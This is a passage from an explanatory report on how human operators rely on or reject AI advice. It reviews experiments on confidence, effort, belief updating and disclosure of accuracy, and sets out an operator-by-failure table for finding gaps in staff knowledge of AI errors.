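| Wrong answers where the AI was wrong, without its advice | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Wrong answers where the AI was wrong, with its advice | 69.6% | 79.6% |

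The tutors followed less of the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Since they were no more accurate alone, skill can't justify their extra caution. They would have got 80% right by following the AI every time.

The tutors also seem to have been no better than the online participants at telling when the advice was wrong. Right advice corrected 28% of the tutors' errors, but wrong advice changed 37% of their right answers to wrong ones. For the online participants, the figures were 52% and 56%. These are rough group estimates, because the researchers didn't collect initial answers, but neither group shows any sign of being able to tell right advice from wrong.

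Chen and colleagues suggest that the tutors were sceptical of the AI or confident in their own expertise, but didn't measure confidence. The groups also differed in age, with the tutors averaging 22 and the online participants 39. Tutors may also have had their own views about good praise, in which case some of their "errors" were disagreements with the answer key written by two senior tutors and a learning scientist.

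If experienced staff in a workplace test had lower RAIRs than newer staff whose first answers were equally accurate, that would suggest unwarranted professional confidence. The tester should then ask the experienced staff why they rejected a sample of the AI's answers, in case they are applying a different standard.

### Following all of the advice or only some of it

Two people with the same skill and the same opinion of the AI can still differ in what they do with that opinion. Suppose the AI gives yes-or-no advice that is right 80% of the time, and the person has no other information. Following it every time gives 80% right answers. Following it in a randomly chosen 80% of cases, and giving the opposite answer in the rest, gives only 68%:

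- The person follows right advice in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases.
- The person rejects wrong advice in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases.

Psychologists call this second strategy probability matching, because the person's rate of following matches the rate at which the advice is right. Matching lowers accuracy less for someone who can work out an answer of their own. An operator who is right 60% of the time alone, and follows the AI in a random 80% of cases, will get 76% right (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6).

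Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, had 138 students respond to alarms while doing another demanding task. The alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, and about 10% responded to all or none. In the 25% condition, ignoring every alarm would have been right 75% of the time and matching 62.5% of the time, so ignoring them all would have been better if false alarms and missed alarms were equally bad. But missing a real alarm is often far worse than checking a false one, in which case responding to every alarm can be best even if most are false.

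The 90–10 split seems to vary with the situation. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) reviews later experiments in which the ability to check an alarm changed people's strategies. In a simulated chemical plant (Manzey et al., 2014), most people used an extreme strategy when they had no way to check, either following or ignoring at least 90% of alarms. When they could check, far fewer ignored the alarms, even if checking took more effort. A heavier workload on their other task led them to ignore alarms again.

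Schuler points out that an overall rate can hide a change of strategy. Someone who follows every output in the first half of a test and none in the second will appear to have followed half of them at random. The tester should plot an operator's responses in order before concluding that the operator was matching.

If the AI is right 80% of the time, matching would give a RAIR near 0.8, an RSR near 0.2 and a sum near 1 in a two-stage test. An operator who rejects outputs because of a worthless clue could get the same ratios. Repeating some cases a few weeks later could distinguish the two, since an operator relying on a clue should reject mostly the same outputs again and one rejecting at random should not. If the tester truthfully tells the operator that the next batch is more or less reliable, and the acceptance rate rises or falls accordingly, that would also be a sign of matching.

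### Passing decisions to others

Some people prefer to leave decisions to someone else, which psychologists call buckpassing. Others gather and weigh information carefully before deciding, which is called vigilance. In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) gave 810 volunteers a questionnaire measuring both tendencies, then asked them to sort ten statements about nutrition into facts and myths. Participants could ask to see ChatGPT's verdict on each statement and then its explanation. Four of the ten verdicts were wrong.

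People who scored high on buckpassing looked at the AI's verdict for 33% of statements, compared with 25% among low scorers. They were also more likely to say they had relied on the AI most or all of the time (20% against 12%). After opening an explanation, people took 14 seconds on average to answer. This time was 0.4 seconds shorter for each extra point on the 12-point buckpassing scale and 0.5 seconds longer for each extra point of vigilance.

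These differences are too small to predict what one operator will do. Mei and colleagues measured three decision styles, the third being hurried, anxious deciding. Together, the three accounted for less than 1% of the variation in whether people looked at a verdict. The link between buckpassing and looking was no longer quite significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, knowledge of nutrition and opinion of AI (p = 0.06).

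The experiment also doesn't show that buckpassers over-rely. When the AI was wrong, people who had looked at its verdict were right 23% of the time, compared with 57% for people who hadn't. But people chose when to look, and they probably looked more often when they were unsure about a statement. High scorers on buckpassing did slightly worse than low scorers after seeing wrong verdicts, but the difference wasn't significant.

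A standard two-stage test would miss part of this tendency because it shows the AI's output in every case. A tester could add a block in which operators choose when to see the output. Frequent requests, quick final answers and a low RSR would all fit buckpassing, but they would also fit low confidence in one's own decisions, which earlier research has linked to buckpassing. Comparing operators who were equally sure of their first answers would help separate the two, because a true buckpasser should defer even when fairly sure. A questionnaire score alone is a poor reason to treat an employee differently.

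### Effort, time pressure and rewards

An operator may know enough to catch a wrong output but not make the effort to do so. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". Across three experiments, they gave people seven problems designed so that a wrong answer comes easily to mind. In a well-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

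Participants could consult a chatbot on each problem. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer on some problems and the tempting wrong answer on others, chosen at random. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8% of the problems right. People with access to it got 71.0% right when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on a little over half of the problems and followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time.

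The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were ones people tend to give anyway, so some of those who "followed" it would have made the same mistake alone. Access to a wrong chatbot reduced correct answers from 45.8% to 31.5%, a loss of about 31%. If the people who consulted it were otherwise like everyone else, the loss among them was around 60%. That is still a large effect, but the 80% isn't comparable with 1 − RSR. Accepting a wrong answer also doesn't prove that someone made no effort, because a person can check an answer and fail to find the mistake.

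In the second experiment, a 30-second time limit cut accuracy without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%. But people didn't use the chatbot more often (49.9% of problems with the limit and 53.9% without), and they followed its wrong answers at about the same rate (72.3% and 74.6%). Across all three experiments, people who rejected a wrong answer were much less likely to find the right one when they were under time pressure. A rushed operator may therefore do worse mainly because their own answers get worse.

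The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether motivation helps. Roughly half of the participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every problem whether they had been right. The others got neither the bonus nor the feedback.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the chatbot's wrong answer after consulting it | 20.0% | 42.3% |
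| Accepted the chatbot's right answer after consulting it | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Right on a problem without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Right when the chatbot was set to be right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Right when the chatbot was set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

People in the group given a bonus and feedback rejected more than twice as much wrong advice and accepted slightly more right advice, so greater suspicion alone doesn't explain the difference. But they were also much better at solving the problems without the chatbot. In the group without a bonus or feedback, wrong advice cut accuracy from 42.4% to 30.7%, so people kept about 72% of their right answers. In the group with both, it cut accuracy from 64.2% to 45.5%, so people kept about 71%. Right advice corrected similar shares of the two groups' mistakes, 45% and 47%.

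The improvement may therefore have come mostly from people working out more of the answers themselves. Each person did only one problem without the chatbot, so these survival rates are imprecise, and a 10-point difference between the groups could easily go unnoticed. A gain in people's own accuracy would still be valuable to an employer, but it wouldn't prove that they had learned to judge the AI.

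Shaw and Nave didn't test the bonus and the feedback separately. The bonus could have made people try harder, but the feedback could have taught them that the problems were full of traps or that the chatbot was often wrong. An employer who introduced only a bonus might get a much smaller effect.

Individual differences in effort and ability are also hard to separate. Across all three experiments, people who enjoy effortful thinking and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were more likely to reject a wrong answer and find the right one. In the second experiment alone, neither trait predicted how often people followed the chatbot. People who do well on intelligence tests may find these problems easier, and so catch more errors with the same effort.

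People who give very quick final answers after disagreeing with the AI, both when it is right and when it is wrong, may be making little effort. Speed alone is weak evidence, because an operator with good reason to always follow the AI can also answer quickly. Taking longer doesn't always help. In the tutor experiment, written explanations and highlighting raised the time per case from about 6 seconds to between 10 and 13, without significantly improving accuracy.

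A better check is to offer a bonus for right answers on a random half of the test, with no feedback until the end. If an operator's RSR is higher on that half and their RAIR is about the same, lack of effort was probably part of the problem. The tester should also compare first answers on the two halves, since the operator may just be solving more cases unaided. One operator's results will usually be too noisy for this comparison, so it works best across a team.

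Low effort on one task can also be a sensible choice when an operator has several. In Schuler's experiments, people looked for threats in images with an automated aid while also keeping a moving target on course. They accepted some loss of accuracy on the images to give the other task more attention. An employer who sees the same pattern should check the operator's workload before concluding that they are careless.

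## Reasons in what people believe and have seen of the AI

Good self-calibration helps operators judge their own answers, but they also have to estimate how often the AI is right. Suppose two operators are each right 70% of the time alone and know it, while the AI is right 80% of the time and nothing indicates which of its outputs are wrong. One operator thinks the AI is right 90% of the time and follows it in every disagreement. The other thinks it is right 60% of the time and never follows it. Their ratios would be at opposite extremes despite their equal skill and self-knowledge.

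An operator forms some beliefs about the AI before using it. The rest come from the outputs they have seen and how convincing those outputs looked.

### How the same ten outputs can lead to different beliefs

A simple model treats a starting belief as a number of imagined past outputs. Suppose an optimist starts out believing the AI is right 90% of the time, as firmly as if they had seen 10 outputs and 9 were right. A sceptic starts at 50%, as if 5 out of 10 were right. Both then see the same 10 real outputs and learn that 8 were right. Adding the real outputs to the imagined ones gives the optimist 17 out of 20, or 85%, and the sceptic 13 out of 20, or 65%. Both have moved towards the 80% they observed, but a sceptic who is right 70% of the time when working alone would still reject the AI's advice.

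The order of the outputs does not affect this calculation, because the totals are the same, but it does affect people who give recent outputs more weight. Suppose two operators both start at 70%, and after each output they move a fifth of the way towards 100% if it was right or towards 0% if it was wrong. One sees the two errors first and the other sees them last.

| Belief about the AI's accuracy | Errors first | Errors last |
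|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70% | 70% |
| After 2 outputs | 45% | 81% |
| After 8 outputs | 86% | 95% |
| After 10 outputs | 91% | 61% |

If these operators had given every output equal weight, and their starting belief as much weight as ten outputs, both would have finished at 75%.

Real people may give more weight to the latest outputs or to the earliest. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reviews earlier research that found both patterns. If the earliest outputs carry more weight, the operator who saw the errors first would end up with the lower estimate. Errors may also count for more than successes. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey studied people diagnosing faults with an automated aid and found that the aid's failures changed trust more than its correct recommendations did.

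Biswas and colleagues measured how much people change their beliefs about an AI's accuracy after seeing its answers. In their 240-person experiment, mentioned earlier, participants did ten questions in each of three tasks. On each question they chose whether to answer or let the AI answer, then saw the AI's answer and the right one, and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time. Before each task, they also said what their estimate would be if the AI's next answer were right, and if it were wrong. Those replies show how firmly someone holds their initial belief. A person at 50% who says that one right answer would raise their estimate to about 55% is giving that belief as much weight as ten past outputs.

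People changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as the calculation required. At that rate, after seeing the same ten outputs, the optimist in the example would end at 87.5% and the sceptic at 57.5%, narrowing the gap between them from 40 points to 30. Some of the shortfall may be measurement error, because noise in people's answers about how firmly they held their beliefs would also make their updates look too small.

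### Expectations carried over from other tasks

The AI in this experiment was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel-planning questions and 90% of the questions about images, and the order of the tasks varied at random. Of every 10-point difference in people's beliefs about the AI, 3 to 4 points carried over from one task to the next.

The AI's true accuracy in the previous task also predicted people's next starting estimate when the researchers left people's final estimates out of the analysis. Because the order was random, this is better evidence than the earlier correlation that experience on one task changed expectations of the next. The earlier correlation could arise just because some people are optimistic about everything.

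A person who knows nothing about an AI's travel planning has some reason to think worse of it after watching the AI fail at grammar, so Biswas and colleagues are too strict in treating any carry-over between tasks as irrational. Carry-over becomes a mistake when people expect the AI's abilities to be more correlated than they are. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. Two operators could therefore disagree about an AI's contract reviews because one has seen it draft emails well and the other has seen it do arithmetic badly.

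People who were generally more willing to trust automation started with higher estimates, by about 8 points for each extra point on a five-point scale of willingness. People who knew more about AI also started out more optimistic, so an employer can't assume its best-informed staff will be the most cautious.

When the researchers considered people's estimates of the AI's accuracy together with their self-confidence, a 10-point higher estimate raised the odds of handing the AI the question by about a fifth, while 10 points more self-confidence lowered those odds by about a seventh.

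Expectations can also shift in a whole population. In *Do People Rely on ChatGPT More Than Their Peers*, Fu and Hanaki (2024) asked students to estimate how much of a news article a human had written, then gave them advice from ChatGPT, other students or linguists. Students' prior beliefs about an adviser predicted both whether they changed their answer and how far they moved it. In the main experiment, students relied on ChatGPT more than a later group relied on the linguists. But when the researchers repeated the ChatGPT condition alongside the linguists, students relied on the linguists more. Fu and Hanaki suggest that beliefs about AI detection had changed in the meantime, although the two rounds also involved different students. If they are right, a reliance benchmark from several years ago is a poor comparison for an employer's new recruits.

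### Errors on easy cases and errors on hard ones

People can judge two AI systems differently even when both make the same number of errors, depending on which cases the systems get wrong. In 2006, Madhavan and colleagues had people search for targets with an automated aid. Those who saw the aid fail on easy cases trusted it less, and they also disagreed with it more on difficult cases. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) reports a similar reaction among 33 people who rated a simulated AI that highlighted people near railway tracks. The average rating, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 53.0 when the people the AI missed were in plain sight and 66.2 when they were hard to see.

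Participants in Müller's experiments also judged the AI on assessing danger, which it wasn't designed to do. Their ratings depended most on where people stood relative to the tracks, even though the instructions explained that the AI could only detect people and not judge whether they were in danger.

A larger experiment, presented in April 2026, found that the placement of errors had much less effect. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, for which they would write the instructions themselves and earn 50 cents for each success. A random draw set the price, and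 anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. People therefore had no reason to bid more or less than they thought the chance was worth.

| Failures in ten attempts | Average bid | Expected winnings at the same success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

More failures lowered the bids only slightly. Between the first and last rows, the expected winnings fell by 20 cents and the bids fell by 6. Participants may have doubted their own ability to write good instructions or disliked the risk of losing money. That could explain why all the bids were low, but it probably doesn't fully explain why failures lowered them so little. This weak response looks more like the slow updating that Biswas and colleagues found.

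People who had seen failures on easy diagrams bid an average of 23 cents, and those who had seen failures on hard diagrams bid 25 cents. The difference was not statistically significant, but the margin of error was about 2 cents, so an effect of around 3 cents, the same as that of two extra failures, can't be ruled out.

There were also signs of the older pattern. Failures on easy diagrams lowered people's stated expectations of how useful AI would be to them more than failures on hard ones did. The evidence is weak, since the p-value of 0.036 comes from a test for an effect in one direction only, and would be about 0.07 in the usual two-way test. Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five failures on easy diagrams bid less than those who saw five on hard ones. Anthis and colleagues found this difference in bids by exploring the data afterwards,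 so it needs to be tested on new data.

One possible reason the results differ is that people in the diagram experiment always learned whether the tool had failed. At work, operators often have to judge the AI by whether it agrees with them, which makes errors on easy cases much easier to notice. Suppose an operator judges 100 yes-or-no cases, getting 95% of the 50 easy ones right and 55% of the 50 hard ones. Two AI systems each make 20 errors on these cases, one only on easy cases and the other only on hard cases.

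| | All errors on easy cases | All errors on hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI's actual accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Agrees with the operator on easy cases | 29.5 of 50 | 47.5 of 50 |
| Agrees with the operator on hard cases | 27.5 of 50 | 25.5 of 50 |
| Accuracy as judged by agreement | 57% | 73% |

An operator who uses agreement as a guide would rate the first system 16 points lower, even with no special dislike of easy errors. The same habit makes weaker operators underrate the AI most. The two operators at the start of the report were right 95% and 60% of the time when working alone. An AI that was right 80% of the time agreed with the first operator in 77 of 100 cases and with the second in 56. The second operator had the most to gain from following the AI, but would think it was right little more than half the time.

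How much people distrust an AI after it makes an easy error also depends on what they infer from the error about other cases. A human colleague's mistake on a simple task is a good reason to doubt their harder work, but this reasoning is less reliable for language models, which can fail at simple tasks and succeed at difficult ones. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) summarises experiments in which people assumed that language models find the same things difficult as humans do. In related work, people who saw how another person did on one task could predict how that person would do on a second, but they made poor predictions about a language model.

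### Learning what the AI's confidence scores mean

Some AI systems give a confidence score with each output, which could help an operator decide when to rely on it. But a score of 80% may not mean that the AI is right 80% of the time, and operators can differ in how well they learn what it does mean. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this with 200 participants in *Learning to Trust*. Each participant watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, saw which colour the AI picked as the most common and its confidence score, and judged whether the AI was right. They did this 50 times, learning the answer immediately after each judgement.

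Each colour in fact had the same number of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time in all four versions of the experiment, but the scores meant something different in each.

| Version | People's accuracy, first ten trials | People's accuracy, last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard scores | 62% | 86% |
| Scores too high | 55% | 87% |
| Scores too low | 62% | 88% |
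| Higher scores when the AI was wrong | 42% | 69% |

With standard scores, people accepted 72% of right answers and 48% of wrong ones in the first ten trials, and 90% and 18% in the last ten. They had become much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Li and Steyvers explain the improvement with a learning model. In it, each person has a level of baseline trust and a sensitivity to the AI's confidence:

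log-odds that the AI is right = baseline trust + sensitivity × log-odds of the stated confidence

Log-odds express a probability on a scale where 50% is zero, higher probabilities are positive and lower ones are negative. When the AI states a confidence of 50%, the last term is zero and only baseline trust matters. After each answer, the person adjusts their baseline trust and sensitivity, and they adjust more when the outcome surprises them more. If the AI claims 90% confidence and is wrong, both fall. If it claims 10% and is wrong, baseline trust falls slightly, but sensitivity rises because the low score was a good warning.

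At the start, people took a stated confidence of 50% to mean that the AI had about a 65% chance of being right. The model's average values imply that after 50 trials, people whose AI gave scores that were too high took it to mean about 13%, and those whose AI gave scores that were too low took it to mean about 92%. Both groups had learned well, since a score near 50% almost always went with a wrong answer for the first group and a right one for the second. Two operators with these different histories could draw opposite conclusions from the same score on a new system.

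People found it much harder to learn that high confidence was a bad sign. In that version, 44% were still right at most 60% of the time in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the others. According to the model, these people ended up ignoring the scores, while the successful learners reversed their interpretation. The successful learners' estimated learning rates were also much faster, but this nearly restates the result, because the researchers estimated the rates from the same trials they used to identify the learners.

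The experiment shows what people can learn under very good conditions. The scores separated right from wrong answers so cleanly that a perfect observer could have been right 97% of the time. Participants also saw about 25 errors in about nine minutes and were told the truth after each one. An operator whose AI is rarely wrong, and who hears about errors weeks later if at all, would have far less to learn from.

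### Telling people how accurate the AI is

An employer can reduce differences in belief more directly by telling operators how often the AI is right. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*. Their 545 participants read five transcripts from a 1950s television show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person, and guessed who was telling the truth in each. They then saw an AI's guesses and could keep their own or switch. The AI was right on one, two or three of the five, and the researchers told half of the participants how many.

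| AI's accuracy | Switched, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy disclosed | Change in people's accuracy, hidden | Change in people's accuracy, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% of transcripts | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | +10 points | +10 points |

When people didn't know the AI's accuracy, they switched about equally often whether it was good or bad. On average, they expected each of the three AIs to be right 60% of the time. The worst AI therefore lowered their accuracy to 5 points below their unaided level, and telling them how accurate it was removed the loss. Telling them made no difference with the best AI, which was as accurate as they expected. People who expected the AI to be more accurate also switched more often, so part of the variation between individuals came from their beliefs.

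Disclosure had a clearer effect on switching than on accuracy. With the worst AI, the two groups ended with almost the same accuracy, at 26% right without disclosure and 25% with it. The group without disclosure had lost 5 points only because it started higher, and that difference was due to chance, since nobody had seen the AI's accuracy yet. The drop in switching from 22% to 14% doesn't depend on where the groups started.

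Even 14% was too much, because an AI that is right 20% of the time does worse than random guessing among three contestants, which would be right a third of the time. When the AI picks one contestant, the other two share the remaining 80% chance of being correct, so an operator with no idea of the answer would do better to stick with either of them.

Disclosing the AI's overall accuracy should bring operators' acceptance rates closer together, but it won't make anyone better at spotting errors. It can also help a tester explain an operator's low RAIR. If the operator takes more advice after learning that the AI is right 80% of the time, they had probably underestimated it. If nothing changes, overconfidence in their own answers is a more likely explanation. The tester can also ask operators to estimate the AI's accuracy, but should wait until they have given all their final answers. When Bhattacharya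 and colleagues asked for the estimate before people decided whether to switch, the question changed how often people switched to the worst AI's guesses.

### Tone, timing and the decision to check

How or when an AI presents an answer can make it more persuasive without making it more likely to be right. Visible agreement between assessments had this effect in the used-car experiment. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of product reviews influenced people most when they appeared before the reviews and when they were negative. People who had already read the reviews often didn't change their opinion.

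The AI's tone may also affect how much people rely on it. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult factual questions with a chatbot's answers, three of which were correct. Half of the participants saw plain answers. The other half saw the same answers with emojis, emotional words and an opening line praising the question. Everyone could search the web or consult other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

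When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that people agreed with it were about twice as high in the warm version (p = 0.03), and they were also nearly twice as high when it was right (p = 0.06). Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases over-reliance, but the two effects are so similar that warmth probably made people more willing to agree in general, which would raise RAIR as well as lower RSR. Even this general effect is uncertain, because it wasn't significant when the researchers analysed all the answers together (p = 0.08).

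Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked the answers. Checking depended almost entirely on the person and hardly at all on the question. Eighty-two participants visited ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People who reported more trust in chatbots were much less likely to check, but they reported it after the task, so some may have based their answer on what they had just done.

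Checking web pages did not predict more right answers, perhaps because the researchers chose questions on which online sources conflict. People's sense of which questions the chatbot would get wrong was no more useful. When they thought a question was hard for it, they were much more likely to reject its answer, whether right or wrong. They gave these ratings after answering, so disagreeing with the chatbot may have led them to rate the question as hard, rather than the reverse.

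In a workplace test, operators should see the outputs in the same wording and layout as in their daily work. If the AI normally answers in a friendly tone in a chat window, a test that shows only "yes" or "no" could underestimate how often staff accept its answers. The tester can also record whether operators open the source material before giving a final answer. Two operators with the same low RSR may need different help if one never checks the source and the other checks it in every case but still misses the AI's errors.

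## Using differences between operators to find gaps in their knowledge of AI failures

An operator who rejects half of an AI's wrong outputs might catch about half of every kind of error, or all the errors of one kind and none of another. Sorting the errors by failure mode distinguishes these cases, which RSR alone can't do. Comparing operators within each failure mode then shows which failures everyone recognises, which only some recognise and which nobody has noticed.

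### The operator-by-failure table

Suppose 12 operators use an AI that reads suppliers' invoices and recommends whether to pay them. The tester works through four steps:

1. Collect the AI's past errors from audits, complaints and the developer's own tests, and group them by what the cases have in common. This AI approves duplicate invoices that carry a new number, misreads the currency on some foreign invoices, and treats credit notes (which record money the supplier owes the company) as bills.
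2. Choose several wrong outputs from each group. Add right outputs on ordinary invoices and on any kind of case where staff seem to distrust the AI, in this example handwritten invoices.
3. Give every operator the same cases as a two-stage test.
4. Count how many outputs in each group each operator rejected in their final answers.

The table shows how many of the five outputs in each group each operator rejected.

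| Operator | Duplicates (AI wrong) | Currency misread (AI wrong) | Credit notes (AI wrong) | Handwritten (AI right) | Ordinary (AI right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
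| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| **Operators who rejected 4 or 5** | **11** | **6** | **1** | **6** | **1** |

The team rejected half of the 180 wrong outputs, but the rate was 87% for duplicates, 50% for misread currencies and 13% for credit notes. Eleven operators caught the duplicates, so only Operator 10 needs help with those. Six caught the currency errors and could teach the rest of the team, but almost nobody knows about the credit note errors.

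Operator 7 was the only person who caught these errors, but may not know how to recognize them. This operator rejected every wrong output but also nine of the ten right ones, which probably reflects a habit of rejecting almost everything. The table needs right outputs as well as wrong ones to show this.

The handwritten invoices show a different kind of gap. The AI reads them correctly, but half of the operators reject its output, which suggests they wrongly believe it fails on handwriting. People do form false beliefs like this at work. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* describes a hospital alert for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that didn't tell staff why it had flagged a patient, so they made up their own explanations. One nurse wrongly believed that it searched medical records for keywords, and one doctor told colleagues to trust it because it was probably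 smarter than clinicians. If the operators who reject handwritten invoices all learned the job from the same person, the belief probably came from that person.

Five cases per group is enough for a first look but not for firm conclusions about one person. Someone deciding by coin toss would reject at least four out of five about 19% of the time, so if all 12 members of a team did this, about two would appear to know about any given failure. If the 12 are a sample from a larger workforce, a result of 6 out of 12 could mean that anywhere from about 25% to 75% of staff know.

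### Agreement can hide shared ignorance

An employer might check quality by having two operators review the same cases and investigating whenever they disagree. The 12 operators form 66 possible pairs. In the table, an operator counts as catching a failure if they rejected at least four of the five outputs.

| | Duplicates | Currency misread | Credit notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators who catch the failure | 11 | 6 | 1 |
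| Pairs who agree with each other | 83% | 45% | 83% |
| Pairs in which both miss it | 0% | 23% | 83% |

Operators agree with each other as often on credit notes, which nearly all of them get wrong, as on duplicates, which nearly all of them get right. A manager who looked only at disagreements would investigate the currency errors and probably miss the problem with credit notes. Adding a second reviewer would also help much more with currency errors than with credit notes, because most pairs include someone who can catch a misread currency.

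Complaints and override records include only failures that someone noticed. To find the others, the tester needs cases with independently verified answers. The tester can start with the wrong outputs that almost everyone accepted and look for what those cases have in common. This won't reveal a failure mode that is missing from the test cases.

### The AI's error boundary

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) use the term "error boundary" for the division between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong. If *x* is a case and *h*(*x*) is the AI's answer, the boundary is a function *f*(*x*, *h*(*x*)) that is true when the answer is right and false when it is wrong. An operator's mental model of the boundary is a function *m*(*x*′) that is true for the cases where the operator trusts the AI. Here *x*′ is the case as the operator sees it, since the operator and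 the AI may have different information. A doctor may know something the AI doesn't, such as that a patient isn't taking their medicine.

The operator-by-failure table compares 12 of these mental models with the real boundary. A model can be too broad, as when someone distrusts the AI on every foreign invoice though it misreads only some currencies. It can also be too narrow. Operator 8 caught three of the five currency errors. If all three were in Canadian dollars, this operator may know that the AI misreads that currency but not that it misreads others.

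Bansal and colleagues watched people form such models in an online game. Players sorted objects on an assembly line into defective and sound ones, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They could not judge the objects themselves, but they could press a button to get the right answer. They earned 4 cents for accepting right advice, lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and got nothing for pressing the button. Accepting Marvin's advice therefore paid off only when it had more than an 80% chance of being right (0.80 × 4 = 0.20 × 16). Players learned after each choice how they had done.

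In one game, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. One player learned to reject its advice on small red circles but kept accepting it on small blue ones. The player then learned to reject it on blue ones too, made a mistake on another red one, and finally worked out that colour didn't matter. Most of this player's mistakes came in the first 45 rounds.

Two properties made an error boundary easier to learn:

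- **Simplicity.** Players scored higher when a single rule with two features, such as "red and square", described all of Marvin's errors than when it took two such rules. They also tended to do worse when each object had more visible features, because there were more possible rules to consider.
- **Consistency.** When Marvin made errors only on objects that matched the rule, players' choices improved over time, even if it sometimes got those objects right. When it was wrong on 85% of the objects that matched and 15% of those that didn't, only about half of the players chose well in any round, and they barely improved.

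The result on consistency may partly reflect the payments. When Marvin was wrong on 15% of the other objects, accepting its advice on them earned an average of only 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with 4 cents when it was always right about them. A player who had learned the rule perfectly would still have lost money on some of those objects. Bansal and colleagues also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of players to exclude careless ones, which probably removed some who had tried and failed to learn. They hired only 25 people for each version. *Navigating AI Errors (2026)* still describes research comparing patterns of AI errors as scarce in its abstract.

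If the findings hold, two equally accurate systems can produce different results because staff find one system's errors easier to learn. Bansal and colleagues suggest that it can be worth giving up a little accuracy for a simpler error boundary. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models (2021)* makes a similar suggestion after an experiment in which researchers rigged AIs to fail in particular situations during simulated battles. One AI failed when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this could lure the enemy out of that corner and use the AI where others would have had to switch it off.

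People can miss even a simple failure if they rarely encounter it or never learn that the output was wrong. For example, each operator might see one credit note a month and never hear that the company paid an amount it was actually owed. A failure like this may be easy to fix just by telling people about it.

Updates can also make a good mental model out of date. Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 cases right, and an operator who knows which 20 it gets wrong solves those correctly without it, and so scores 100. An update fixes 10 of the 20 errors but introduces 5 new ones in cases the operator has learned to trust. The AI's score rises from 80 to 85, but the operator's falls from 100 to 95. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams (2019)* looks at how to update an AI without undoing what its users have learned. One measure of compatibility is the share of previously right outputs that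 stay right, which here is 75 out of 80, or 94%. The tester should redo the operator-by-failure table after any update that changes where the errors fall.

### Why operators miss a failure

Eight of the 12 operators accepted all five wrong outputs on credit notes, but perhaps not for the same reason. Some may not know that the AI fails on credit notes. Others may know this but be unable to tell a credit note from a bill, or may be able to tell them apart but not check which one they have. An operator may have had a good reason for a decision that the answer key marks as wrong. Four tests help to separate these causes.

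| Cause | Expects the AI to do badly on these cases? | Right without the AI? | Better after hearing about the failure? | Better with more time or a reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't know the AI fails here | No | Often | Yes | A little |
| Knew, but couldn't spot the errors | Yes | Rarely | No | A little |
| Could spot the errors, but didn't look | Yes | When they take care | A little | Yes |
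| Had a good reason to decide otherwise | Either | Gives the same answer | No | No |

The causes can overlap. Some operators have never heard of the failure and also can't recognise a credit note. Telling them about the failure won't improve their performance, so they will look like people who already knew about it unless the tester has asked what they expected.

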